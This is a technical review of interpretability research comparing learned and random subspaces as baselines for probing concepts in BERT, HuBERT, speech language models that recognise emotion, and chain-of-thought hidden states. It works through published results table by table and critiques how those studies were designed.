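The gap between learned and random subspaces is a poor measure of how good a subspace is. In HuBERT, the gap is 41 points for speakers and only 29 for phones, yet the phone subspace is much better because it nearly matches the full space, while the speaker subspace falls 31 points short. The speaker gap is large mainly because random directions decode speakers so badly. This gap is evidence that the learned directions are far better than arbitrary ones for telling speakers apart, but they still miss much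 of what HuBERT encodes about speakers.

Random subspaces are just as useful for interpreting purity. Naowarat and colleagues describe the purity of the learned profession subspaces in BERT as below the optimum, since gender is 86.5% decodable from the logistic-regression subspace and 73.4% from the LEACE one. But gender is 95.4% decodable from random subspaces of the same size, so both learned subspaces contain less gender information than expected by chance.

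The paper gives only the average of five draws, which is a small sample. The 0.6-point gap in fine-tuned BERT could easily reverse with other draws, but gaps of 24 points or more are too large for this to matter much.

### More than one subspace for the same concept

Retention shows that a subspace is sufficient for reading a concept, but not that other subspaces are worse, and in BERT some are about equally good. The next table gives the accuracy (in percent) for each concept after removing the subspace.

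| Model and concept | Random removed | Logistic regression removed | LEACE removed | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 99.1 | 98.7 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| BERT, profession | 74.3 | 63.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, gender | 96.1 | 92.7 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, profession | 84.2 | 84.1 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| HuBERT, phones | 87.6 | 85.6 | 29.6 | 7.8 |
| HuBERT, speakers | 77.4 | 63.0 | 54.4 | 2.7 |

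Logistic regression finds a subspace from which gender is 99.3% decodable, but removing it leaves gender 98.7% decodable. A linear probe for two classes uses a single direction, so BERT must contain a second direction, perpendicular to the first, from which gender is almost as decodable. A study of how the first direction relates to the directions for professions, for example, might reach different conclusions if it used the second. Naowarat and colleagues argue that researchers should check both retention and complement accuracy before analysing the geometry of a concept subspace.

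In fine-tuned BERT, the logistic-regression subspace for professions is nearly indistinguishable from a random one. Retention is 84.7% for the learned subspace and 84.1% for the random one, and accuracy after removal is 84.1% and 84.2%, respectively. The LEACE subspace has about the same retention, but removing it cuts accuracy to 38.0%, so only complement accuracy distinguishes it from the other two.

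Many directions can be used to read gender, despite LEACE's low complement accuracy. A direction works for reading if it picks up the difference between the class averages without too much noise. Deletion is more constrained because the averages will still differ unless it removes the line along which they differ, and with two classes there is only one such line. "The gender direction" therefore makes more sense as a name for the direction one deletes than for a direction one reads.

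Measures of overlap can also depend on which concept one starts from. Removing LEACE's gender subspace from BERT lowers profession accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.5%, while removing its profession subspace lowers gender accuracy by 14 points. With 28 classes, the profession subspace has far more room for overlap than the gender subspace. Some of the overlap may also come from the data, if some professions in the biographies have more women than others.

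### Do the ranks match?

The paper never says that the random and learned subspaces have the same rank. It describes most of its subspaces as having as many dimensions as there are classes, but it calls the two-class gender subspace one-dimensional. Read literally, the recipe for the random baseline gives K dimensions for K classes. Discriminant analysis, the covariance method and LEACE give at most K − 1, because the deviations of the class averages from the overall average, weighted by class size, sum to zero. The random subspaces may therefore have one more dimension than the learned ones.

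One extra direction makes little difference for 28 professions, 39 phones or 40 speakers, but it could matter more for gender. Given the 95.4% that 28 random directions achieve in BERT, the formula for random subspaces gives about 60% for one direction and 65% for two. The measured 60.3% doesn't show whether one or two directions were used, because averages over five such small subspaces vary a lot and the genders are not equally common. An extra direction helps the baseline, so it can't explain why the learned subspaces did better.

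Differences in variance are a more serious concern, because the study matched the subspaces only on their number of directions. It would have been informative to include the subspace of the directions in which the states vary most. Naowarat and colleagues left out such unsupervised methods because they can't target a chosen concept. But that would make them a good baseline, since a subspace learned from labels should beat them if the labels are useful.

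### Speakers outside the fitting data

For HuBERT, the researchers used states from the eleventh of its twelve layers, which is the best layer for phonetic tasks. They fitted the subspaces on five hours of audiobook recordings by 40 people. The probes learned from 240 minutes of speech by 40 other people, and the test used another 100 minutes by that second group. (Because the phone probes hear familiar voices at test time, their scores may be somewhat inflated.)

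All three parts share the same 39 phone labels, but the speakers used to fit the subspace do not appear in the other two parts. The speaker probe can still learn the 40 speakers it has to name, so only the subspace has to generalize to new speakers, and it does so poorly. The probe scores 48.9% in LEACE's speaker subspace and 54.4% after that subspace is removed, compared with 79.9% in the full space.

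To test whether the new speakers were the problem, Naowarat and colleagues refitted the LEACE subspace on the recordings that also train the probe. Retention rose to about 76%, and complement accuracy fell to 2.7%, the majority-class rate. (In the paper's table of these results, some values for the two setups appear to be in the wrong cells. The values here are the ones that fit its text.)

The improvement in retention shows that about 40 directions are nearly enough to tell 40 people apart, provided the directions were chosen for those people.

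The drop in complement accuracy is much less informative, because LEACE guarantees it when the probe is trained on the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE makes the class averages coincide on those data, so a linear probe has nothing to learn and can only predict the most common speaker, whatever information the test recordings still contain. The three-way split avoids this by training the probe on separate data, where the averages no longer coincide exactly and the probe can use the differences. Removal also fails to generalise in the phone results, where accuracy is still 29.6% afterwards, against a majority-class rate of 7.8%, even though the phone labels don't change.

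The researchers then fitted LEACE on recordings of 1,172 speakers and varied how many directions it kept. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the phone accuracies calculated from purity and interference.

| Fitted on | Directions | Speakers, inside | Speakers, after removal | Phones, inside | Phones, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 speakers | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 11.7 | 87.5 |
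| 1,172 speakers | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 11.0 | 87.6 |
| 1,172 speakers | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 87.4 |
| 1,172 speakers | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 86.0 |
| 1,172 speakers | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 69.8 | 82.9 |
| 1,172 speakers | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 63.4 |

With 40 directions, fitting on nearly thirty times as many speakers adds 12 points of retention, but retention remains well below the 76% for directions fitted to the test speakers themselves. The best 40 directions for voices in general are evidently not the best 40 for any particular group of people. Reaching 76% for new speakers takes about 300 directions, and with that many, phones are 39.5% decodable from the speaker subspace.

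This overlap is less damaging than it looks. Phones can be decoded with 57.7% accuracy from only 40 random directions, while the speaker subspace needs more than 400 to reach that level. Removing 300 directions lowers phone accuracy by less than two points and cuts speaker accuracy to 11.3%. Phone accuracy falls steeply only when one tries to remove the last traces of the speaker. However, the study has no random baseline for the larger subspaces, so part of the rise in speaker retention may come from the number of directions alone. A random subspace with 700 of the 768 directions would presumably do very well too.

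The speaker results also qualify earlier work on speech models. Several studies had used the centroid method and found phone and speaker subspaces nearly perpendicular, which suggested that the models encode the two separately. In this experiment, speakers were only 18.1% decodable from the centroid method's speaker subspace, while phones were 61.3% decodable from it, slightly more than from random directions. Removing this subspace left phone accuracy almost unchanged, but the subspace holds too little speaker information to show much about where HuBERT encodes speakers.

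Naowarat and colleagues also tested HuBERT's other layers, using LEACE fitted on 40 speakers. Speaker retention was higher in the early layers, but so was the accuracy remaining after removal. No layer had a speaker subspace that both worked for new speakers and contained most of the speaker information. They expect the same difficulty wherever the fitting data can include only a sample of the possible classes, as with faces.

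### Random labels as a control for rank

A subspace can have far fewer dimensions than its concept has classes. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for the fewest directions a probe needs to predict a grammatical property of a word from its BERT or ELMo representation. For each rank d, they trained a projection to d numbers together with a small network that predicts the label from those numbers. They chose the lowest d whose accuracy was within 5 points of the best for that layer.

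Their control uses Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in a new way, comparing the number of directions needed for real labels with the number needed for random labels. The table gives the accuracy and the number of directions for three of BERT's layers.

| BERT layer | Real tags | Random tags | Real grammatical links | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 81% in 4 | 77% in 26 | 60% in 13 | 80% in 7 |
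| 4 | 88% in 6 | 80% in 128 | 77% in 13 | 79% in 10 |
| 12 | 85% in 10 | 68% in 256 | 76% in 20 | 65% in 11 |

A probe needs between 4 and 10 directions to predict the 45 part-of-speech tags, and up to 256 to predict the random tags. BERT's states must therefore vary in more than a few dimensions, or a few directions would be enough for the random tags too, so a lack of variation can't explain the low ranks. Hernandez and Andreas conclude that the low dimension is a property of the linguistic features.

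Grammatical links are an exception, because the random version needs fewer directions than the real one in every BERT layer they tested. They suspect that the random version is too easy, since it has only three labels and the probe may memorise the one for each word. The number of directions needed therefore depends partly on how many distinctions the labels make, whether or not the model represents them, and partly on the accuracy the probe has to match. For random labels on grammatical relations in the last layer, 24 directions were enough, but only because the best probe's accuracy was barely above 20%.

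We don't know whether random directions would do nearly as well as the learned ones, and the same is true of Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe. Random labels also can't show whether the learned subspace is the only good one. For example, Hernandez and Andreas found that in many layers the subspace for all tags contains a smaller one that is enough to tell verb tags apart. This nesting might look different in another subspace with equally high retention, by Naowarat and colleagues' argument.

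### Unrelated nouns as a false concept

Methods that look for a low-dimensional subspace always return one, even for a concept that doesn't exist. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by treating a list of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain", "door" and "bread", as a concept. It applied the same methods to this list and to six real concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week.

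Their scores come from steering, so they are not comparable with probe accuracies. The researchers draw random points from the subspace a method has found and mix them into a language model's state while it answers a question. A second language model judges whether the answer mentions the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The final score, from 0 to 2, combines these judgements with the variety of examples across answers.

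If the methods recover real structure, the nouns should score low and improve as the rank increases, because unrelated words should need more directions. Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, and with some methods in Qwen-3.5-4B, some real concepts scored below the nouns. In those cases, a subspace's score isn't evidence that it captures the concept. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the methods failed to recover these concepts, or that the concepts have a shape the methods can't describe.

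The control may be part of the problem, because its nouns are not entirely unrelated to the concepts they are supposed to contrast with. The list includes "bus" and "train", which are also examples for the real concept of vehicles, and "bird", which is a category of animals.

A second control in the same study is closer to a random-subspace baseline. It samples points in all directions around the average state for a concept, ignoring the learned directions. In Gemma-3-1B this control scored 1.39, compared with 1.54 to 1.59 for methods that sample from a learned subspace around the same average, so most of the score came from the location of the subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored only 0.32, compared with about 1.2 for those methods. Some of that difference came from damage to the model, since the fluency of its answers also fell to 0.64 out of 2. A random control for steering can therefore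 score badly because it disrupts the model, even if its directions are no less related to the concept than the learned ones.

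## Emotion in speech language models: the answer readout against random directions

Every subspace compared so far was either random or learned from data. Researchers can also choose directions using a model's output weights, which determine which parts of the final state can change the model's answer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, used such a subspace to study why speech language models, which take recordings as input and reply in text, often fail to name a speaker's emotion.

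The study tested five systems on two collections of acted English speech. It used 4,900 clips from 91 speakers in CREMA-D and 10,073 clips from 10 speakers in VESUS. Each clip is happy, sad, angry or neutral, and the prompt lists these emotions as options A to D. Four versions of the prompt rotate the emotions so that each emotion appears once under each letter.

### Where the accuracy is lost

Averaged over the ten combinations of system and corpus, the generated answers were correct 47.4% of the time. A linear probe on the state from which the model predicts its answer letter reached 75.2% on speakers who were not in the probe's training data, though the speech models themselves may have been trained on recordings of those speakers. The majority-class rate is 25.9% for CREMA-D and 25.0% for VESUS. All figures below are accuracies in percent.

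| System and corpus | Generated answer | Best linear rule on the option scores | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 39.9 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, VESUS | 56.7 | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 37.0 | 41.0 | 66.8 |
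| Qwen2-Audio, VESUS | 36.8 | 43.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, VESUS | 35.9 | 43.0 | 62.9 |
| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 25.9 | 28.6 | 56.6 |

The middle column divides the loss into two parts. Before it answers, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in these experiments it outputs the token with the highest score. Peng and Nuchged trained a small linear classifier on only the differences between the logits of the four answer options. This classifier beat the model's own choices by 9.7 points on average, so the logits contain information about emotion that is lost when the model picks the highest one. Using the full state adds another 18.1 points.

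Part of the first loss comes from a constant preference for certain letters, and correcting it requires no emotion labels. Suppose a model gives option A an average probability of 0.4 over all clips and the other three 0.2 each. Because the four emotions are about equally common and rotate through the letters, the averages should be equal. Lowering A's logit by log 2 (about 0.69) relative to the others compensates for the preference. This kind of correction improved the generated answers in all ten conditions, by 1.0 to 13.9 points.

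The second loss suggests that the state holds emotion information that never reaches the option logits, but it is harder to interpret because the full-state probe has an advantage over the classifier on the logits. A linear probe for four classes reads at most three directions, and the option logits also have three independent differences. The full-state probe can use the emotion labels to choose its three directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, while the output weights fix the other three in advance. Replacing the classifier on the logits with a nonlinear one left most of the gap, so the classifier's linearity doesn't explain most of the loss, but the full-state probe still has the advantage of choosing its directions.

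### Three subspaces of the same rank

To compare directions on more equal terms, Peng and Nuchged defined three kinds of three-dimensional subspace.

The native readout comes from the output weights. Each token has its own row of weights, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the state. Suppose the state has five numbers and the four option letters have the following rows.

| Option | Row of output weights | Logit for the state (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 3, 4) |
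|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 4.0 |
| B | (0, 2, 0, 1, 0) | 3.4 |
| C | (0, 0, 2, 1, 0) | 3.2 |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 3.0 |

Subtracting D's row from the others leaves (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). These three differences span the native readout, V₃, which here consists of the first three positions. Changing the fourth number raises or lowers all four options together. That can't change their order, but it affects whether the model answers with one of these letters at all. The span of the four original rows, V₄, therefore also includes the fourth position. The fifth number has no effect on any option. If it were 4 for angry voices and −4 for all others, a probe could detect anger perfectly, but the model's choice of letter would not depend on it.

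Peng and Nuchged built the random subspaces with the standard recipe, but also removed the vectors' components in V₄, so the subspaces lie entirely outside it. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Excluding four dimensions out of a few thousand hardly changes what can be decoded from random directions.

The selected subspace also lies outside V₄, but its construction uses emotion labels.

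1. Take the states of the training speakers and remove their components in V₄.
2. Fit a multinomial logistic regression, which is the linear probe used throughout, to predict emotion from what is left.
3. Keep the three leading directions of its weight matrix, found by a singular value decomposition.

For each of the three kinds, a new probe learned to predict emotions from the three readings of the training speakers' states and was scored on the other speakers. This part of the study sampled 2,000 clips per corpus and held out 46 speakers from CREMA-D and five from VESUS.

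Direction selection and probe training used the same speakers, whereas Naowarat and colleagues used separate data for the two steps. Reusing the data can make the classes look better separated in training than they are, but it doesn't inflate the test score, because neither step used data from the test speakers.

Comparing the native subspace with a random one is fair because neither depends on emotion labels. The output weights existed before anyone chose the recordings, and the random directions depend only on a random seed and on V₄. Comparing the selected subspace with the native one is unfair because only the selected subspace was fitted to the task. If it performs better, its directions may be better than the model's own, or the labels may just have helped to find good ones.

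Labels played a small part even in the fair contrast. The comparison used a layer slightly below the top, where V₃ only approximates what will reach the answer. To choose this layer, Peng and Nuchged applied the output weights for words such as "happy" and "angry" to the training speakers' states and took the layer where this most accurately predicted the emotion labels. That choice could favour directions taken from the output weights, but the effect is probably small because the native readout uses the weights for letters instead of emotion words.

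### The native readout against random directions

The table gives held-out accuracies in percent. "Draws beaten" is the number of the 20 random subspaces that scored below the native readout.

| System and corpus | Native | Random, average | Random, range | Draws beaten | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 89.0 | 61.8 | 50.6–71.9 | 20 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 73.2 | 52.8 | 47.9–58.3 | 20 | 85.8 |
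| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 93.7 | 86.9 | 83.1–90.8 | 20 | 94.0 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 60.2 | 46.7 | 39.9–52.1 | 20 | 82.3 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 34.2 | 32.0 | 29.6–36.1 | 17 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, VESUS | 46.3 | 35.9 | 31.5–39.4 | 20 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, VESUS | 46.4 | 35.1 | 31.7–39.2 | 20 | 56.1 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, VESUS | 67.0 | 56.1 | 51.1–60.7 | 20 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 40.8 | 37.2 | 30.5–42.9 | 16 | 56.3 |
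| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 25.9 | 27.7 | 24.9–31.1 | 2 | 48.1 |

The native readout beat the random average in nine of the ten conditions, by 2.2 to 27.2 points, and the 95% intervals for these differences exclude zero. (The paper's text gives 3.7 points as the smallest of the nine, but its supplementary results show a difference of 2.2 points for Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D.) The exception is Phi-4-MM on VESUS, where the native readout scored 1.8 points below the random average, with an interval from −3.3 to +0.1.

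Two of the nine wins are weaker than their intervals suggest. For Kimi-Audio on VESUS, the interval runs from 2.6 to 4.7 points, yet four of the 20 random subspaces beat the native readout. The interval is computed after averaging over the random subspaces, so it reflects uncertainty from the choice of speakers but doesn't show whether the native readout stands out among individual subspaces. With five speakers, even the estimate of speaker uncertainty is unreliable. The native readout is only about one standard deviation above the random subspaces' average, both here and for Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D. It beat every random subspace in seven conditions, which is a better count of how often it clearly stands out.

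For Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the 20 random subspaces scored between 50.6% and 71.9%. Comparing the native readout with only one of them could have understated or overstated its lead, which ranged from 17 to 38 points depending on the subspace.

The highest random baseline is 86.9%, for Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D. Random directions can decode emotion this well if emotion accounts for a large share of the variance. The native readout beats this baseline by only 6.8 points, but that reduces the error rate from 13.1% to 6.3%. Leads measured in points therefore aren't comparable between conditions with very different baselines.

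The random subspaces match V₄ in rank but not in variance. Peng and Nuchged compared pairs of clips that differed in emotion and found that, for Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D, the difference within V₄ averaged 13% of the state's length. The states of the underlying language model have about 3,600 numbers, so four random directions would carry only about 3% of the state's length, even if the whole difference were as long as the state. The native directions therefore vary unusually strongly, and random directions with the same variance would have been a harder baseline to beat.

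This isn't surprising so close to the output, where the states must differ for the model to answer with different letters. A win for the native readout may therefore mean little more than that the model's answers are related to the emotion. Phi-4-MM fits this explanation, since its generated answers were barely better than the majority-class rate on either corpus. The comparison also shows, as the poor answers alone couldn't, that the emotion is 66.8% decodable from Phi-4-MM's selected directions on CREMA-D but hardly present in the directions that determine its answer.

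### When labels choose the winner

The selected subspace beat all 20 random subspaces in every condition, by 7 to 36 points on average. This result is almost guaranteed for any concept a linear probe can decode. In the equal-noise example from the discussion of random projections, one well-chosen direction gives nearly 100% and three random ones give about 62%. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that the selected subspace is a special part of the model.

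The accuracies on new speakers are more informative than the wins. They range from 48.1% to 94.9%, against majority-class rates of about 25%, which is too high for a method that had only fitted noise in the training speakers' recordings. These accuracies are enough to show that a linear probe can decode emotion without using the directions in V₄, so this conclusion doesn't require the random baseline.

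They are also a kind of complement accuracy. The three selected directions should contain everything that the logistic regression found after V₄ was removed. In most conditions, the regression's accuracy is close to that of the full-state probe in the first table, although the two probes used different layers and samples. Most of the emotion information therefore remains decodable after the model's answer directions are removed.

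Peng and Nuchged also trained probes on the native and selected subspaces together. This improved on the native readout alone by 6 to 33 points in eight conditions, which they take as evidence of additional emotion information outside the readout. However, the combination differs from the selected subspace alone by less than half a point in every condition, so the native readout contributes practically nothing that the selected directions don't already provide. "Outside the readout" therefore describes the angles between directions, and perpendicular directions can still carry correlated readings, as in the study by Park and colleagues.

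### Selecting directions with shuffled labels

The selected subspace differs from random ones in two ways. It comes from a fitting procedure that responds to how the states vary, and that procedure uses correct labels. Running the same procedure with wrong labels can isolate the contribution of the correct ones.

1. Shuffle the emotion labels of the training clips, preferably within each speaker, so that every speaker keeps the same number of clips per emotion.
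2. Select three directions exactly as before.
3. Restore the correct labels, train a new probe on the three readings and score it on the held-out speakers.
4. Repeat with many shuffles to get a range of scores.

Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, the wrong labels affect only the choice of directions.

Directions selected with shuffled labels can decode much better than uniformly random ones. When the penalty on large weights is strong, logistic regression finds roughly the directions from the overall average to each class average. With shuffled labels, the classes are random groups of clips, whose averages differ most in the directions in which the states vary most. Selecting directions this way is therefore similar to drawing them at random from the data's covariance. In the equal-noise example, three such directions would typically give around 90%, compared with 62% for uniformly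 random ones. Like drawing from the covariance, this control can be too strict.

Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, used a control of this type in a method for improving a language model by training it on its own answers. From 50 solved maths problems, they computed how the error on the final number depends on the key and value vectors, which the model's attention mechanism uses to pass information between words. They kept the half of the directions with the strongest dependence and projected the vectors onto them while the model generated answers. They then trained the model on those answers without the projection. For the control, they found directions in the same way after shuffling the labels in the solved problems.

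The next table gives the percentage of problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, solved afterwards. GSM8K and SVAMP are two sets of maths word problems.

| Directions kept while generating the training answers | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| All (training on ordinary answers) | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Selected with shuffled labels | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Complement of the selected directions | 16.0 | 24.0 |
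| Selected with correct labels | 23.0 | 32.3 |

The control with shuffled labels tests whether projecting onto any half of the directions helps. It did about as well as no projection, which suggests that training produced the modest improvement over the untrained model and that the further gain depends on correct labels. But each score comes from only 100 problems, so its standard error is about four or five points. The 12-point gap on SVAMP is reasonable evidence, and the 8-point gap on GSM8K is weak. Hao and colleagues present these results as random-subspace controls, although none of the subspaces is purely random.

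Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used shuffled labels to decide how many directions to keep. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models. For a concept such as the last digit of the answer, they averaged the states for each digit and found the directions in which these averages differ most. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept only directions along which the real averages differed more than in 99% of the shuffles. At least one direction passed in 89% of the 1,620 cases without preprocessing, and the subspaces had a median of nine directions.

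A subspace can pass the test even if it carries only a property related to the concept, because shuffling breaks the link between the states and the labels regardless of where the link comes from. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7, so directions that represent this product will also separate the last digits. About 80% of pairs of concepts in the addition task, and about 90% in multiplication, had subspaces that aligned more closely than chance.

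Peng and Nuchged did not report a selection made with shuffled labels, although they acknowledge that the selected subspace's lead over random ones includes a "supervised search advantage". This doesn't affect their finding that emotion is decodable outside V₄, which is based on accuracy for new speakers. But without the shuffled-label control, we can't tell how much of the lead over random directions comes from the labels and how much from the variance of the selected directions. Even with that control, the directions might detect something that only accompanies emotion, such as loudness.

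### Emotion or loudness?

In CREMA-D, angry clips are on average 13.7 decibels louder than sad ones, and the angry clip is the louder one in 98% of angry-sad pairs. The differences in VESUS are smaller.

As a baseline, Peng and Nuchged trained a classifier without any speech model, using ten measurements of each clip that covered duration, the share of voiced sound, pitch and loudness. It reached 64.0% on CREMA-D and 34.3% on VESUS. Ten more measurements, mostly of voice quality and the shape of the pitch curve, raised these scores to 66.4% and 37.8%. On CREMA-D, the selected subspace of Phi-4-MM is only 0.4 points better than the classifier with all twenty measurements, and the native readout of Kimi-Audio is worse than the classifier with the first ten.

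A system could still represent emotion in a way that doesn't depend on these measurements. To test this, the researchers predicted each of the three selected readings from the measurements, subtracted the prediction, and trained a probe on the remainders. For example, if a reading rises by 0.1 per decibel, a clip that is 10 decibels louder than average has a predicted reading 1.0 above average. If its actual reading is 1.3 above average, 0.3 remains. They fitted the predictions on the training speakers only. Because a linear prediction can miss a curved relationship, they repeated the test with boosted trees, a more flexible method. The table gives the accuracies for CREMA-D in percent.

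| System | Selected subspace | After subtracting ten measurements (linear) | After subtracting twenty (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.9 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 94.0 | 84.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.8 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 82.3 | 61.0 | 49.4 |
| Phi-4-MM | 66.8 | 41.3 | 34.7 |

On VESUS, 34.9% to 56.8% remained after the strictest version. Loudness and the other measurements clearly can't explain all of the accuracy for Qwen2-Audio or Audio-Flamingo-3. The evidence for Phi-4-MM is much weaker, because its 34.7% on CREMA-D is only nine points above the majority-class rate.

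The drops don't measure how much of the original accuracy was spurious. People raise their voices when they are angry, so subtracting loudness also removes genuine evidence of emotion. The selected readings could predict 62% to 75% of the variance in loudness across the whole of CREMA-D, but they were much less strongly related to loudness among clips with the same emotion. But the remaining accuracy may come from acoustic properties that nobody measured, and Peng and Nuchged caution against taking it as evidence of an abstract representation of emotion.

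They also adjusted all clips to the same loudness, ran them through the models again and rebuilt the selected subspace. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, which rules out the overall recording level as the main cue. However, the adjusted clips keep their rhythm, pitch and changes in loudness, and the models may already normalise the volume of their input.

### Replacing the selected directions

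Even if the selected directions represent emotion, the model may not use them when it answers. Peng and Nuchged tested this by transplanting part of one clip's state into another. The two clips had the same speaker and the same words but different emotions. If h_r is the receiver's state, h_d the donor's and P the projection onto a subspace, the edited state is

h_r + P(h_d − h_r).

The model then continues from the edited state, and the researchers check whether its answer changes and, if so, whether it changes to the donor's emotion. They compare edits in three four-dimensional subspaces (V₄, a selected subspace and a random one) and also replace the entire state. The first four result columns give the percentage of answers that changed, over 400 pairs and four prompts per condition. The last column gives the average size of the selected edit relative to the V₄ edit.

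| System and corpus | V₄ | Selected | Random | Entire state | Size, selected / V₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 33.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 62.8 | 2.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 36.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 0.40 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 11.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 88.3 | 0.74 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 19.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35.5 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 7.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 27.4 | 1.15 |
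| Qwen2-Audio, VESUS | 24.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 28.8 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, VESUS | 20.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 0.22 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, VESUS | 13.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 | 0.38 |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 31.4 | 1.14 |
| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 1.09 |

The selected directions changed at most about 2% more answers than the random ones. They also moved significantly more answers to the donor's emotion in only one case, Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, where the difference was 1.1 points. Peng and Nuchged conclude that the emotion information they selected outside the readout is available but has little influence on the answer.

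As in Nadaf's fine-tuning experiment, the random directions carry too little of the state to be a demanding control. The comparison with V₄ is more useful. It is strongest for Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, where the selected edit changed far fewer answers than the V₄ edit despite being more than twice as large. For Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS, the selected edit was less than a quarter as large as the V₄ edit, so its small effect is weaker evidence.

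The large effect of V₄ follows partly from how V₄ is constructed. Replacing V₄ at the last layer replaces the option logits themselves, and the test was only a few layers earlier. The result is useful mainly because it shows that the method can change answers when it should.

The conclusion about unused information looks narrower in light of the results for replacing the entire state. With Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D, replacing the entire state changed 88.3% of the answers, while replacing V₄ alone changed 11.8% and replacing the selected directions changed 0.4%. Much of what determines the answer at this depth must therefore lie outside V₄, in directions that the selection missed or in combinations that a four-dimensional edit can't transfer. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that their result applies only to the directions they selected.

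One likely reason for the small effect is that a direction can be good for reading a concept but poor for changing it, as LEACE and discriminant analysis illustrated. In the earlier example, the state is (y + n, n), and a probe reads the concept y by subtracting the noise n. Suppose the receiver is (1.3, 0.3), with y = 1, and the donor is (−0.7, 0.3), with y = −1. Transplanting only the direction that the probe reads gives (0.3, 1.3), from which the probe reads y = −1, as intended. But if the model answers according to the sign of the first number, its answer stays the same, because 0.3 is still positive. Transplanting the direction in which the class averages differ would have given (−0.7, 0.3) and changed the answer.

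Peng and Nuchged took their directions from the weights of a logistic regression, which are suited to reading out emotion. With four classes, these weights have only three independent directions, so the fourth dimension of the selected subspace was probably arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues used the directions in which class averages differ, and removing them lowered the models' arithmetic accuracy by 12.6 points on average. The studies differ too much in tasks, models and number of directions to compare directly, and Kumar and colleagues did not generally exclude the answer directions. Still, repeating the emotion experiment with differences between class averages, restricted to the space outside V₄, would be a fairer test of whether the model uses the information there.

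Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. For Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the researchers repeated the replacement at eight depths, selecting new directions each time. At layer 20 of 32, the selected directions changed 3.7% more answers than random ones, about twice as many as V₄ did at that depth. The edit raised the logit of the donor's emotion relative to the other options by 0.19 on average, usually too little to make it the highest. Nearer the output, V₄ had much more influence and the selected directions had less. In this one condition, the model therefore uses some emotion information outside the readout, mostly in its middle layers.

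## Chain-of-thought states: separating content from position

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) examines whether a probe can identify which states in the chain already contain enough information to answer the question. The emotion study transplanted parts of states to test what a probe had found, but in this paper the transplants come first and supply the probe's labels.

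1. The model reasons through a question, and the researchers save its hidden state at every token of the chain, up to 400 tokens.
2. The same model gets the same question with an instruction to give only the answer.
3. The researchers replace the last state of this second prompt with one saved state from the same layer and let the model continue.
4. If the answer is correct, they label the saved state "recovering". Otherwise, they label it "failed".

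They did this for 9,120 questions from 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, common sense and language, using LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This gave 1.77 million labelled states per layer for LLaMA and 2.24 million for Qwen. On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

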